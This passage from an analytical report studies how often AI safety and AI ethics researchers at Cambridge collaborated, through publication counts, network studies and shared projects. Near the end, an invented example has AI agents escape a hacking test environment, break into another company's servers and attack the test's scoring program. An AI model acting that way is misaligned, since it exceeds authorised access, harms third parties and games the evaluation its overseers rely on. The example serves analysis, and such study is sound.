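The total of seven papers for 2018–2021 could range from five to eleven, depending on how Whittlestone is coded. Counting her on both sides adds four papers, all written with colleagues from AI:FAR or CSER. Leaving her out removes two, the paper on principles and the Nuffield roadmap, because their other Cambridge authors all came from the ethics side.

The AI:FAR-only version may be the least accurate for 2019. Whittlestone wrote both the principles paper and the roadmap with Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave, and both match the subject of the Trust and Society project on her page. She was arguably then an ethics researcher working with other ethics researchers. Counting the papers as cross-camp relies on a label she earned later, when she became AI:FAR's deputy director.

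The fall after 2021 does not depend on how Whittlestone is coded. Without her, the visible total still drops from five papers to none, or from six to two with Weller's missing credits restored. She left Cambridge in 2021, by CFI's dates, and became Head of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, according to CLTR's *Dr Jess Whittlestone appointed Head of AI Policy*. Counting her on both sides after she left would add five papers from 2022 and 2023, but by then she no longer belonged to either programme.

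Her departure was one of several. Alexandrova's post as a project leader ended in March 2020. Nyrup and Liu are now Associate Fellows. Kanta Dihal, who worked on the Nuffield roadmap, moved to London in March 2023, according to Imperial College London's page *Dr Kanta Dihal*. Of the six ethics-side authors on the seven papers, only Cave and Weller still have leading posts at CFI. The decline may be due more to the loss of a particular group of friends and colleagues than to any change in how the camps regarded each other.

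A few people also account for most of the links. Six of the seven papers have Ó hÉigeartaigh or Whittlestone as an author, and five have Cave. If Cave is left out as a director who belongs to no camp, instead of being counted on the ethics side, only his essay with Ó hÉigeartaigh drops out. His other four papers still count because Nyrup, Alexandrova or Dihal also worked on them.

### What the list leaves out

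AI:FAR compiled the list, so the percentages describe its own output. They don't measure the share of the ethics programmes' work that involved AI:FAR, which could be much smaller. The list also omits at least one joint paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Adding it would bring the early total to nine of 46 papers, counting Weller's missing credit, and make the later fall slightly steeper.

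Policy submissions, which the count excludes, show the same pattern. AI:FAR lists ten, and two are cross-camp, but only if Whittlestone is coded as AI:FAR. Both date from 2019. She wrote one with Nyrup and Cave on why value judgements should not be automated, and the other with Alexandrova and the philosopher Karina Vold on the harms of online targeting.

The list seems to stop in late 2024, about a year after the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) opened in November 2023. Academic papers often take a year or more to write and publish, so the list covers too little time to judge whether the institute changed anything.

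Cave's CFI page lists a selection of his work, mostly with Dihal. It includes *The Whiteness of AI* and the edited book *AI Narratives*, but no paper with an AI:FAR researcher. The page does record other kinds of contact. In November 2020, Cave, Dihal, Weller and Whittlestone all contributed to a university magazine feature on AI, and in January 2021 Cave gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk alongside Simon Beard of CSER.

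Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney do not appear in AI:FAR's list of 87 papers and reports. McInerney's absence is notable because she and Belfield lead a global politics project together, and might be expected to publish jointly, though papers may not be the project's purpose. The list is too early to include papers from 2025 or 2026.

Drage and AI:FAR researchers have written on at least one common subject, the European Union's AI Act. Her entry in a database of computer science authors, *Eleanor Drage*, lists two papers from 2025 on helping developers to follow the Act in a way that promotes justice. *Comment on the EU's world-first AI regulation* (Whittlestone, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) responded to the law on CFI's website when it was still a proposal. All seven of its authors were researchers at AI:FAR, on the safety side of CFI, and none came from the ethics programmes.

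AI:FAR researchers also studied ethics subjects without their ethics colleagues at CFI. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes work by one of them, Alexa Hagerty, on inequality in the use of AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. She wrote with people from two London institutes, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In 2024 AI:FAR listed papers by Hernandes and Corsi on political bias in language models and on the diversity of news in Google's search results. An outsider would probably class these as AI ethics, but they don't count as cross-camp because no one from CFI's ethics programmes wrote them. The count therefore understates how far AI:FAR's interests extended into ethics.

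### Why so few joint papers may mean little

Humanities scholars often write alone or with one regular partner, and they publish books. Cave wrote a book on immortality by himself and edited volumes with others. The first publication listed on Eleanor Drage's University of Cambridge page is a work she wrote with Federica Frabetti. Such scholars may write few papers with anybody, so the lack of papers with AI:FAR doesn't necessarily mean they avoided its members.

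By contrast, only eight of the 87 papers and reports by AI:FAR's researchers have a single author, and some have dozens. A machine learning researcher can join a large paper by contributing one section or one experiment. A philosopher or a scholar of gender studies is less likely to join such a paper, and a university may give her little credit for being the fourteenth of twenty authors. This could explain why the later cross-camp papers include Weller, who works on machine learning, but no one from Narratives and Justice.

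Disciplinary habits cannot fully explain the low numbers, however. Cave and Dihal wrote together repeatedly, so they were willing to share a byline. Cave had also written with Ó hÉigeartaigh more than once by 2020, so he was willing to work with someone from the safety side. Habit alone should have kept the numbers low in 2019 too. Changes of staff and of subject are better explanations for the decline, although AI:FAR's list does not show which was responsible. Nor can a publication list show whether people avoided each other, because it does not record whom they asked to write with them or who refused.

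### The divide across the whole field

Roytburg and Miller drew the 6,442 papers in their study of the wider field from a pool of 102,329. They covered four general machine learning conferences, five language processing conferences, and three that specialised in ethics or safety (AIES, FAccT and SaTML). They used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".

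On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model then removed nearly half of the 11,831 matches. Of the papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609, or 9.5%, matched both.

Roytburg and Miller's main result, that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp, leaves out links with the many mixed authors. They also report the share for each camp, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and the three figures are consistent only if those links are excluded. For every 100 links between safety and ethics authors, the camp figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay inside a camp.

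The separation is strong among the authors that Roytburg and Miller do cover. They count 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors with at least two papers. If these people chose co-authors without regard to camp, only about half of their co-authorship links would be within a camp.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections between the camps to 5% of papers, but in their results they attribute them to the best-connected 5% of authors. To test how far the field depends on these people, they removed the 100 best-connected authors, which raised the share of links inside a camp from 83.1% to 85.8%. Removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. The change was gradual because the network had thousands of other authors, whereas CFI and CSER had perhaps three people connecting the camps.

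The 83.1% and the Cambridge percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Cambridge was about as divided as everyone else. Roytburg and Miller counted links between pairs of people, while the Cambridge percentages are based on counts of papers. The paper on principles has four authors and so six pairs. With Whittlestone coded as AI:FAR, three of those pairs cross the divide, but the paper counts once as cross-camp.

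Roytburg and Miller's labels also come from the words in a paper, while the Cambridge labels come from people's programmes. They treat "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms, so much of AI:FAR's work on regulating powerful AI would count towards ethics, although the researchers were concerned about extreme risks. Under this method, an AI:FAR researcher could appear to connect the two camps just by writing about both alignment and regulation.

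The samples also hardly overlap. None of the seven visible cross-camp papers from Cambridge could appear in Roytburg and Miller's data, because five were published in journals, one was a report, and the conference paper on principles came out in 2019, before their period begins in 2020. Only about eight of AI:FAR's 87 entries appeared from 2020 onwards in the main proceedings of the twelve conferences they studied.

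### An older map

A project called JUST AI found a similar pattern within AI ethics, where disagreement about extinction was not the issue. Alison Powell of the London School of Economics led the project, with support from a British research council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Powell (2021), in *JUST AI*, mapped articles and authors who wrote about justice. The map separated writings on justice within AI ethics from writings on "data justice", a term from social research for fairness in how institutions collect and use people's data. Only a few authors connected the two.

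One would expect these groups to talk to each other, since they share a subject, a vocabulary and mostly the same political concerns. Their separation suggests that scholars split into clusters for ordinary reasons, such as where they trained and which journals they read. A lack of links between safety and ethics is therefore weak evidence of hostility. The map is also older and narrower than Roytburg and Miller's. It covers a small number of papers on one theme and includes no safety camp, so it cannot measure how wide the gap between safety and ethics was in 2021.

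The project's other early maps came from searching Web of Science, an academic database, for "AI ethics", "data ethics", "data justice" and "responsible AI". Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping AI and data ethics* reports that publications under these terms formed largely separate clusters, but warns that this could change with more keywords and data. Hickman, Powell and Bard (2021), in *The JUST AI network*, went further and wrote that "research makes a network appear, rather than describing one that exists". Some links do exist before anyone maps them, such as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's joint essay, but the quotation is a fair warning about the Cambridge count, in which a decision about one researcher's label more than doubles the early total.

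In the JUST AI maps, a handful of journals, including *Science and Engineering Ethics*, helped connect clusters by publishing work from several of them. Similarly, five of the seven Cambridge papers appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Philosophy & Technology*, the *BMJ* or *Science*, which people from both camps might read. A paper at FAccT or a safety workshop would mostly reach one camp.

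## The projects and courses the two groups shared

Co-authoring a paper does not prove that people developed its ideas together. There is little enough joint work at Cambridge to check, case by case, what each side contributed and whether the result would hold without one side's part.

### The rhetoric of an AI race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, asked what happens when governments and companies describe AI development as a race. They wrote the five-page paper in November 2017, when China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI and industry laboratories were competing for a small pool of talented researchers. They considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, such as that developers might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict between states might become more likely. They also discussed what AI researchers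 could do about these risks and looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

The authors were running the two centres at the time, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award*. They presented the paper at the first AIES conference, where it shared the best paper prize with a study on visualising how a machine learning system reaches its decisions (AIES, *Best Paper Award*, 2018).

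Corner-cutting is a standard worry in AI safety, because a developer who expects a rival to finish first has less time for testing. The interest in rhetoric is closer to CFI's programme on narratives and justice. According to the centre, researchers in that programme worked with the Royal Society to study how stories about intelligent machines affect the way people research, receive and regulate the technology. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument depends on both. The risk of corner-cutting explains why talk of a race matters, and that talk helps to explain how rivals who would prefer to cooperate could end up racing. The part on rhetoric also lets them suggest more than that everyone slow down.

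However, Cave was a philosopher interested in narratives, and the paper is not about people whom AI systems are already harming. It is good evidence that catastrophic-risk researchers can make a shared argument with humanities scholars, but weaker evidence that they can do so with researchers who study discrimination.

The same circle also met at a workshop run by GoodAI, an AI company. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership list Cave among the participants, along with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Jaan Tallinn of CSER. Rosa and her colleagues summarise two dangers of a race for transformative AI, that developers might neglect safety procedures to deploy faster and that most people might not share in the benefits. Safety researchers more often raise the first danger, and ethics researchers the second.

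In *AGI* (2019), a set of slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh extended the theme to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He gave both centres as his affiliation. He described simultaneous competitions over national strategy, talent, business and military uses, and noted that competition can drive innovation as well as concentrate power. In 2020 he, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu and others looked for a remedy. According to AI:FAR, they examined the basis for mistrust and hostile rhetoric between the regions that lead in AI, and identified ethical points on which those regions already agreed.

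### From principles to tensions

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research on education, welfare and justice, commissioned a much larger project to guide the new Ada Lovelace Institute. In *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) set out to determine which research on AI ethics should come next. They reviewed more than 100 academic papers, along with policy documents and news articles, and held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts.

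They found wide agreement on the main issues, such as bias, and on values such as fairness. But people used these words in different senses, paid too little attention to conflicts between values, and lacked evidence about what the technology could do and what different groups of the public thought of it. One of their examples was fairness in healthcare. An engineer told only to make an algorithm fair would not know which meaning of fairness to use. If fairness means equality, the algorithm should produce equal outcomes for all groups of patients. If it means helping the worst off, it should do as much as possible for the group with the worst outcomes, even if the average falls. If it means holding people responsible only for their free choices, somebody has to decide whether smoking and obesity are free choices.

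Whittlestone and colleagues put conflicts between values at the centre of the roadmap. They chose four and illustrated each with an invented case:

- Accuracy and fairness. A court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend. The software is accurate on average, but it wrongly marks black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones.
- Personalisation and solidarity. An insurer forecasts each customer's needs so precisely that better-off people stop supporting public services for everyone else.
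- Better services and control over personal data. A hospital short of money gives a company its patients' records in return for faster diagnosis, and the patients cannot tell how the company will use them.
- Convenience and self-actualisation. An automated assistant translates, answers scientific questions and makes art, so its users no longer practise these skills themselves.

The way to resolve such a conflict depends on its cause. In a true dilemma, more of one value always means less of the other, and people have to choose. In a dilemma in practice, current methods force a trade-off that better methods might remove. For example, accuracy can conflict with transparency because the most accurate models tend to be complicated, but they need not stay impossible to understand. A false dilemma arises when, for example, a company claims that it must sacrifice privacy without looking for another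 way to reach its goals.

For true dilemmas, the team warned against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, because converting every value into a number can hide disputed judgements. They preferred public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with help from experts. This could make the result legitimate to people who disagreed with it, though the choice would still be hard.

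Four of the five authors, including Whittlestone and Nyrup, made the philosophical case separately in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019). The paper compares AI ethics with bioethics, which has used the principles of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice for decades. Even strong supporters of those principles accept that doctors and policymakers also need an account of how to apply them in particular situations and balance them when they conflict. A House of Lords committee had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. But some algorithms that cannot do this diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors. Patients might reasonably accept such an algorithm, and a flat rule would deny them the choice.

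The safety side contributed little to the roadmap, which reads as one argument because it is almost entirely about ethics. José Hernández-Orallo helped with the research, and Haydn Belfield and Huw Price commented on drafts. The team limited themselves to "short- to medium-term issues", left longer-term challenges to others, above all Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and recommended that someone examine how the two sets of priorities were related. Safety appears mainly as one example of a conflict between the short and the long term, in which getting the benefits of AI quickly may mean giving up extreme caution about advanced systems.

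Influence in the other direction, from ethics to safety, is easier to see. In AI:FAR's *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation*, which describes one of the programme's research themes, the safety researchers ask how to get beyond high-level principles and "how can tensions between principles be navigated". They also ask which norms established now would most improve the effects of more powerful AI later. AI:FAR had taken a question from the ethics work and extended it to future systems. Whittlestone probably carried it over, since she wrote both 2019 works and became AI:FAR's deputy director. That makes the change less impressive, because she may have been asking her own question in a new job.

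### AI ethics in a pandemic

Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) wrote *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* for a special issue on AI and Covid-19 that the World Health Organization and the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had commissioned. Governments and health services had to act quickly to save lives, and algorithms could help them track the virus or decide who should receive scarce resources first. But deploying AI rapidly could also damage autonomy, privacy and fairness. Cave and colleagues argued that a principled approach would make AI much more likely to do good, even in an emergency.

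The University of Cambridge publicised the article together with one on inequality that Alexa Hagerty of AI:FAR had worked on for the same issue. Its announcement, drawing on the two articles, says that AI models can hardly produce accurate blood oxygen readings for large numbers of people, because too little data on skin colour is available. It also says that an American prison tool for predicting reoffending, already shown to be racially biased, was being used to manage the risk of infection. These are the ethics camp's usual subjects. The examples also resemble the invented court case in the Nuffield roadmap, which suggests that the conflicts described in 2019 applied directly to the pandemic.

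Cave, Whittlestone and Rune Nyrup had all worked on the 2019 papers. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the safety side, and he and Whittlestone had already written with two colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about the ethical challenges of rapidly expanding the use of AI in a crisis. AI:FAR presented the BMJ article as a sequel to that work. The ethics researchers brought an approach to conflicts between values, and the safety researchers brought an interest in emergencies that they had already applied to the pandemic. The article's opening combines the two in a single line of thought.

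The two approaches fit together partly because both sides already believed that urgency was no excuse for careless deployment, so neither had to give anything up. The catastrophe was also a virus, so Cave and colleagues did not have to decide how much attention an AI catastrophe deserves compared with a biased algorithm. The shared grant helped support their work. They thanked the Leverhulme Trust for supporting them through CFI, and the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, was the other sponsor.

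### Measurement as a meeting point

Ethics and safety researchers both need reliable tests of AI systems. An auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool will treat applicants differently in a new company, and a safety engineer whether a system that behaves well in the laboratory will behave well outside it. Both groups therefore had reason to work with the researchers in CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, who compare the abilities of machines and animals.

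They worked mostly with AI:FAR. AI:FAR lists three papers that show how the partnership developed:

- In 2019 Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh set out characteristics of AI systems that matter for safe design. They then analysed the problems on existing safety agendas in terms of those characteristics. A workshop on AI safety shortlisted the paper for its best paper prize.
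- In 2020 the same four, with Whittlestone, matched safety problems to the literature on different AI techniques. The problems included adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool a system, and value alignment. They wanted to learn which dangers tend to come with which technique, and regarded the paper as an early step.
- In 2023 a larger team that included Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, John Burden and Lucy Cheke wrote "Predictable artificial intelligence".

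Matching problems to techniques is useful because a technique can spread much faster than research on its risks. Engineers who know which problems earlier systems of the same kind had can test for them before deploying a new one. Either group would have struggled to do this alone, because the measurement researchers knew how to describe and compare systems, and the safety researchers knew which failures to look for.

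Predictability matters to both camps. A bank cannot promise to treat customers equally, and a laboratory cannot promise to keep a powerful system under control, if they do not know when their software will fail. But members of the measurement and safety groups wrote the three papers. The nearest link to ethics is a related 2023 paper on how well AI models serve the range of things people ask of them. Karina Vold, a philosopher who had assisted with the Nuffield roadmap, worked on it with Hernández-Orallo, Burden, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anna Korhonen of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

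By 2023 and 2024, evaluation had become a main subject for the safety researchers. Burden and Hernández-Orallo contributed to a proposal for an international consortium to evaluate the risks that advanced AI poses to whole societies. In 2024 they and Manuel Cebrian proposed measuring a language model's risk by the complexity of a conversation with it, and Burden wrote about the dangers and potential of AI evaluation. AI:FAR now describes its work as "heavily focused" on the impacts, evaluation and governance of powerful general-purpose AI.

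Ethics researchers could use the same methods, and the Nuffield team had asked for better evidence of what AI could do. They may be reluctant, partly because safety researchers chose many of the questions. A test of whether a chatbot could help a poisoner is of little use to someone who studies border surveillance. Another possible reason is that tests cannot settle whether anyone should use a system at all, which many ethics researchers consider the most important question. Critics may object to machines judging job applicants even if a recruitment tool passes every test of accuracy and consistency. Measurement is therefore better suited to joint work between safety researchers and ethics researchers who study technical fairness than to joint work with scholars of justice and colonialism.

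### The Global Politics of AI project

The best test of collaboration after 2021 is the project on the international politics of AI that Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield co-chair for their two programmes. According to the Leverhulme Centre's *Global Politics of AI*, they aim to bring researchers together with diplomats, journalists and civil society, defuse harmful language about international competition, and promote ethical AI through cross-cultural work. They also aim to show how histories of colonialism and political violence shape relations between countries over AI.

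The research has three strands. The global ethics strand covers the rhetoric of an AI arms race, barriers to cooperation, and the agreements governments would need to manage the risks of transformative AI. The strand on colonialism uses feminist theory, postcolonial theory and critical race theory to study labour, resource extraction and the treatment of languages. The strand on borders covers the spread of surveillance tools between countries and how these tools revive older nationalist projects.

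Belfield's interests fit best in the global ethics strand and McInerney's in the other two, but the arms race concerns them both. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists ten project members, including the holder of Ó hÉigeartaigh's post, and says the project includes scholars from both CFI and CSER. The project is also part of *Desirable Digitalisation*, so the Mercator grant for ethics research supported work that was designed to cross the divide and chaired by a safety researcher.

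CFI names no publications for the project and refers readers to its list of events, but both chairs have written separately about the project's central theme. According to AI:FAR, Belfield and a co-author warned policymakers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 to beware claims of new arms races. That year he also published an essay with cautionary tales about the physicist Leo Szilard and the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who had both worked on American nuclear weapons or the plans for using them. He drew his evidence from the history of nuclear weapons, which CSER also studies.

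McInerney approached the theme through race. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in the supposed AI arms race between the United States and China. She notes earlier warnings that talk of an arms race polarises countries and undermines safe and ethical AI. She cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper among the existing critiques, which in her view concentrate on international relations and AI safety. She adds to them by showing how racial structures support the idea of an arms race. She is also writing a book on anti-Asian racism and the geopolitics of AI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*.

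In this exchange, an ethics researcher read a paper that a safety researcher had helped to write, accepted its concern and argued that the literature had missed something. Critics of technology elsewhere also used the paper. An essay on AI nationalism from the AI Now Institute, a New York policy think tank where McInerney is a research fellow, uses it to describe the dangers of a "winner takes all mentality".

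McInerney and Belfield agree that race talk is dangerous, but their reasons support different remedies. If the main danger is that rivals will cut corners on safety, an agreement with reliable inspections might be enough, even if the two governments still distrusted each other. If race talk also increases hostility towards Chinese people and others of Asian descent, that harm could continue even if the agreement succeeded. To write a joint argument, McInerney and Belfield would have to connect these reasons, for example by asking whether prejudice leads American officials to overestimate a Chinese rival and so accept risks with their own systems that they would otherwise refuse. Neither camp is likely to ask this question alone, so it is a good test of whether the co-chairs influenced each other's work.

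Other Cambridge academics have since taken up the subject. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) is a collection of essays by people from diplomacy, civil rights, national security and other fields who question whether the United States and China are in an arms race. It is not an output of the project.

### The master's courses and the impact case

In November 2023, CFI's master's course in AI Ethics and Society was entering its fourth year, and the centre had just launched an MPhil, a one-year research master's degree, in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. According to Dorian Peters, as reported by the University of Cambridge, students on the older course included senior staff from most of the major technology companies, lawyers, artists, journalists, and people from city councils and the National Health Service. Such students can take ideas from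 both groups into places that academic papers seldom reach.

Both course titles include "ethics" and neither includes "safety", which suggests that the courses belong mainly to the ethics side, although a course on AI ethics can include a lecture on catastrophic risk. The staff come from both sides. Jonnie Penn, who has a teaching post on the older course, belongs to AI:FAR and to the narratives and justice programme. Henry Shevlin, CFI's Associate Director for Education, is also on AI:FAR's list, and Eleanor Drage and McInerney advise students. Staff posts don't show how many weeks students spend on catastrophic risk, or whether anyone asks them to compare it with present harms.

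The teaching would be joint only if it compared the two camps' concerns. A course could cover biased hiring software one week and superintelligence the next, each with a different teacher, without discussing which deserves a government's attention first. The students would then have to connect the two camps themselves. A single essay question on how a regulator should divide its budget would require more cooperation, because the teachers would have to agree on what counted as a good answer.

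Korhonen planned master's and doctoral programmes at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI that would teach AI scientists both technical skills and the human, ethical and industrial side of the subject. The gap she had in mind, as at the institute's launch, was between engineers and the humanities.

The university makes larger claims for CFI in an impact case, a description of what its research has changed outside the university. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* is the university's account of itself, and nobody should read it as an independent assessment. It credits CFI's research with several results:

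- The British government gave its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, responsibility for AI governance.
- The researchers contributed to a parliamentary committee's report on AI, and to strategies from the American government and the European Union.
- Several AI companies changed their policies.
- The United Nations asked CFI's members to lead one of four tracks at its AI for Good Summit, where they worked on trust in AI.

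The claim about the advisory body has the best support. Cora Govett, a senior official in the responsible government department, said that Cave had helped her team to establish the need for the body and had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Her statement is narrower than the claim, because helping to make the case for a body and shaping its early work is different from deciding its legal remit. The university cites no comparable outside source for the claim about company policies, and it does not name the companies.

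The university says that CFI studies both short-term and long-term questions, but the dangers it lists, opaque algorithms and threats to democracy, are mostly ethics subjects. It credits the results to CFI as a whole, without saying which programme did what. Govett mentions only one researcher, Cave. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether safety and ethics researchers advised the officials together, or whether the university reported their separate successes together.

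### Collaboration, division of labour and shared labels

Division of labour falls between collaboration and working in parallel. Each side does its own part of a common task and the parts fit together, but neither side changes how the other works. A shared label only gives a common name to work that the two sides may have planned separately.

| Case | Best description | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
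| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the AI race | Collaboration | The argument needs both rhetoric and safety |
| Whittlestone and colleagues on principles | Collaboration in one direction | AI:FAR took up the ethics researchers' question |
| Nuffield roadmap | Division of labour | The team left long-term issues to others |
| Cave and colleagues on Covid-19 | Collaboration on an ethics question | The two sides brought related earlier work |
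| Measurement papers | Collaboration, mostly without the ethics camp | Safety and measurement researchers wrote them |
| Global Politics of AI | Division of labour, with some exchange | The co-chairs published separately on a common theme |
| Master's courses | At least division of labour | Staff come from both sides, but the weight given to risk is unclear |
| Impact case | Shared label | The university credits the whole centre |

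The Global Politics project is the hardest to classify. Its chairs may have changed each other's minds in conversation, which would make it a full collaboration. McInerney's use of the 2018 paper is some evidence that they did, but she could have read it without sharing a project with Belfield, as critics in New York did. A sign that Belfield's work on arms races changed because of hers would settle the question, but his 2022 essays came out before her article, so they cannot provide one.

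## The Cambridge argument against dividing near-term from long-term concerns

Soon after their paper on the AI race, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a two-page essay about the divide itself, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. It appeared in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. The journal had invited them to contribute, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers at several other institutions have since cited the essay when trying to reconcile the two camps.

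### Why each side should read the other

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh started from the usual division between "immediate or imminent challenges", such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and less certain, longer-term concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They also counted widespread job loss as a longer-term issue, as Baum noted in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). Each group of issues seemed to have its own community of researchers, and people often saw no connection between them, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called a mistake.

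They argued that near-term and long-term issues are connected in many ways, and they gave each community a reason to take the other's work seriously. Safety researchers should pay attention to the short term because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. For example, if a government appoints inspectors to check facial recognition systems, the same inspectors may later be the first officials to examine a far more capable system, and they would bring the powers and habits they had acquired. A safety researcher therefore has a stake in how well they inspect facial recognition.

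Ethics researchers could in turn use the safety side's big-picture forecasting and contingency planning. Suppose a city is about to sign a ten-year contract for software that allocates social housing. An ethics researcher can test the current version for bias, but she also needs some idea of what the supplier might add by the eighth year.

The reason for safety researchers is stronger, because present harms can affect the outcome they care about most, while ethics researchers gain only a useful method. But the safety researchers' reason covers only present harms that have lasting effects. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, had already described this limit. He wrote that people with a strict long-term view could set aside racially biased software that led American courts to give black defendants harsher sentences, because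 it might make little difference to humanity's distant future. He found this ironic, since they care about future generations because they believe all lives count equally, and that belief also underlies opposition to racial bias.

A safety researcher could therefore accept everything in the 2019 essay and still ignore a harm that has no consequences beyond its victims. The essay gives researchers good reason to read one another's work, but no way to rank the problems.

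### Four dimensions instead of two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several different things at once. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Fake video fits both definitions, because society is already dealing with it and better AI would make it much harder to detect.

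Unclear labels can also lead people to misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom mainly disagreed about how important and tractable the problem was at the time, and that the idea of two opposed camps may have kept them from debating this.

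Prunkl and Whittlestone split the distinction into four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether it concerns effects that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether it concerns effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

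Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two are about time, while the last two are closer to motives for choosing a subject. These motives can conflict, because someone who wants to prevent the largest harms may have to work on speculative questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this conflict might be a central cause of the divide.

Separating capabilities from impacts also raises questions that neither label covers. They asked, for example, whether injustice caused by current algorithms could make society irreversibly less equal. Baum gave a more concrete case in 2020, the B-52H bomber, which the United States built in the 1960s and planned to keep in service through the 2050s. In 2016, some American nuclear weapon systems still used floppy disks from the 1970s. If the air force fitted current AI to the bomber and kept it in use through the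 2050s, that AI would still be helping to aim bombs some thirty years later.

Prunkl and Whittlestone placed research groups on a plot with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. They put the AI Now Institute among present systems and present effects, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI among long-term effects of systems at every level of capability. CFI covered a much wider range of the plot. Whittlestone was describing her own employer, though, and the wide range shows that the centre's staff studied different things, which they could have done without talking to one another.

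The impacts axis is still ambiguous about what counts as long-lasting. A change in privacy norms that lasts fifty years is long-lasting to a sociologist, but someone worried about extinction may have thousands of years in mind, so both could put their work at the far end of the axis and mean different things.

They advised researchers to say whether "long-term" refers to AI systems or to effects on society, and to state the beliefs behind their priorities, as Dafoe had done when he opened a research agenda by saying that it focused on extreme risks. Researchers should also try to understand why others chose differently, and could debate this at conferences and in journals. Following this advice takes little effort, but it requires candour from people who may have chosen a subject for reasons they would rather not publish, such as the availability of a grant.

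### A hiring tool and a break-in

Two invented cases, one typical of each camp's concerns, can test the four dimensions. In the first, a large employer ranks job applicants with software trained on its past hiring decisions, and the software scores women below equally qualified men.

In the second, an AI company tests the hacking skills of its current agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents are supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they break into another company's servers to look for information about how the test's scoring program works.

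| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | Intrusion during a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing and fairly simple | Existing, and able to break into a company |
| Impacts | Immediate for applicants, possibly lasting for their careers | Immediate for the company attacked, possibly lasting through new rules on testing |
| Certainty | High, once an auditor compares the scores | High for the event, low for what it implies about later systems |
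| Extremity | Small for each applicant, large in total if many firms use the tool | Limited here, extreme if later agents attacked vital systems |

The hiring tool is usually labelled "near-term", but its effects can last for decades, as when a woman loses her first job offer at 22 and earns less for much of her career. The next version of the tool may also learn from the current one's decisions. The intrusion falls under the safety camp's subject, systems that do what nobody authorised, which is labelled "long-term". Yet it involves existing systems and does its damage at once. Its only connection to the long-term cluster is how bad a similar event might be with more capable agents.

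The labels also hide a similarity between the cases. The employer wanted good staff and gave the software a record of past hiring to imitate. The AI company wanted to know how well its agents could hack and gave them a score to raise, and the agents attacked the scoring program. In both cases, the system followed a measure that stood in for what people wanted.

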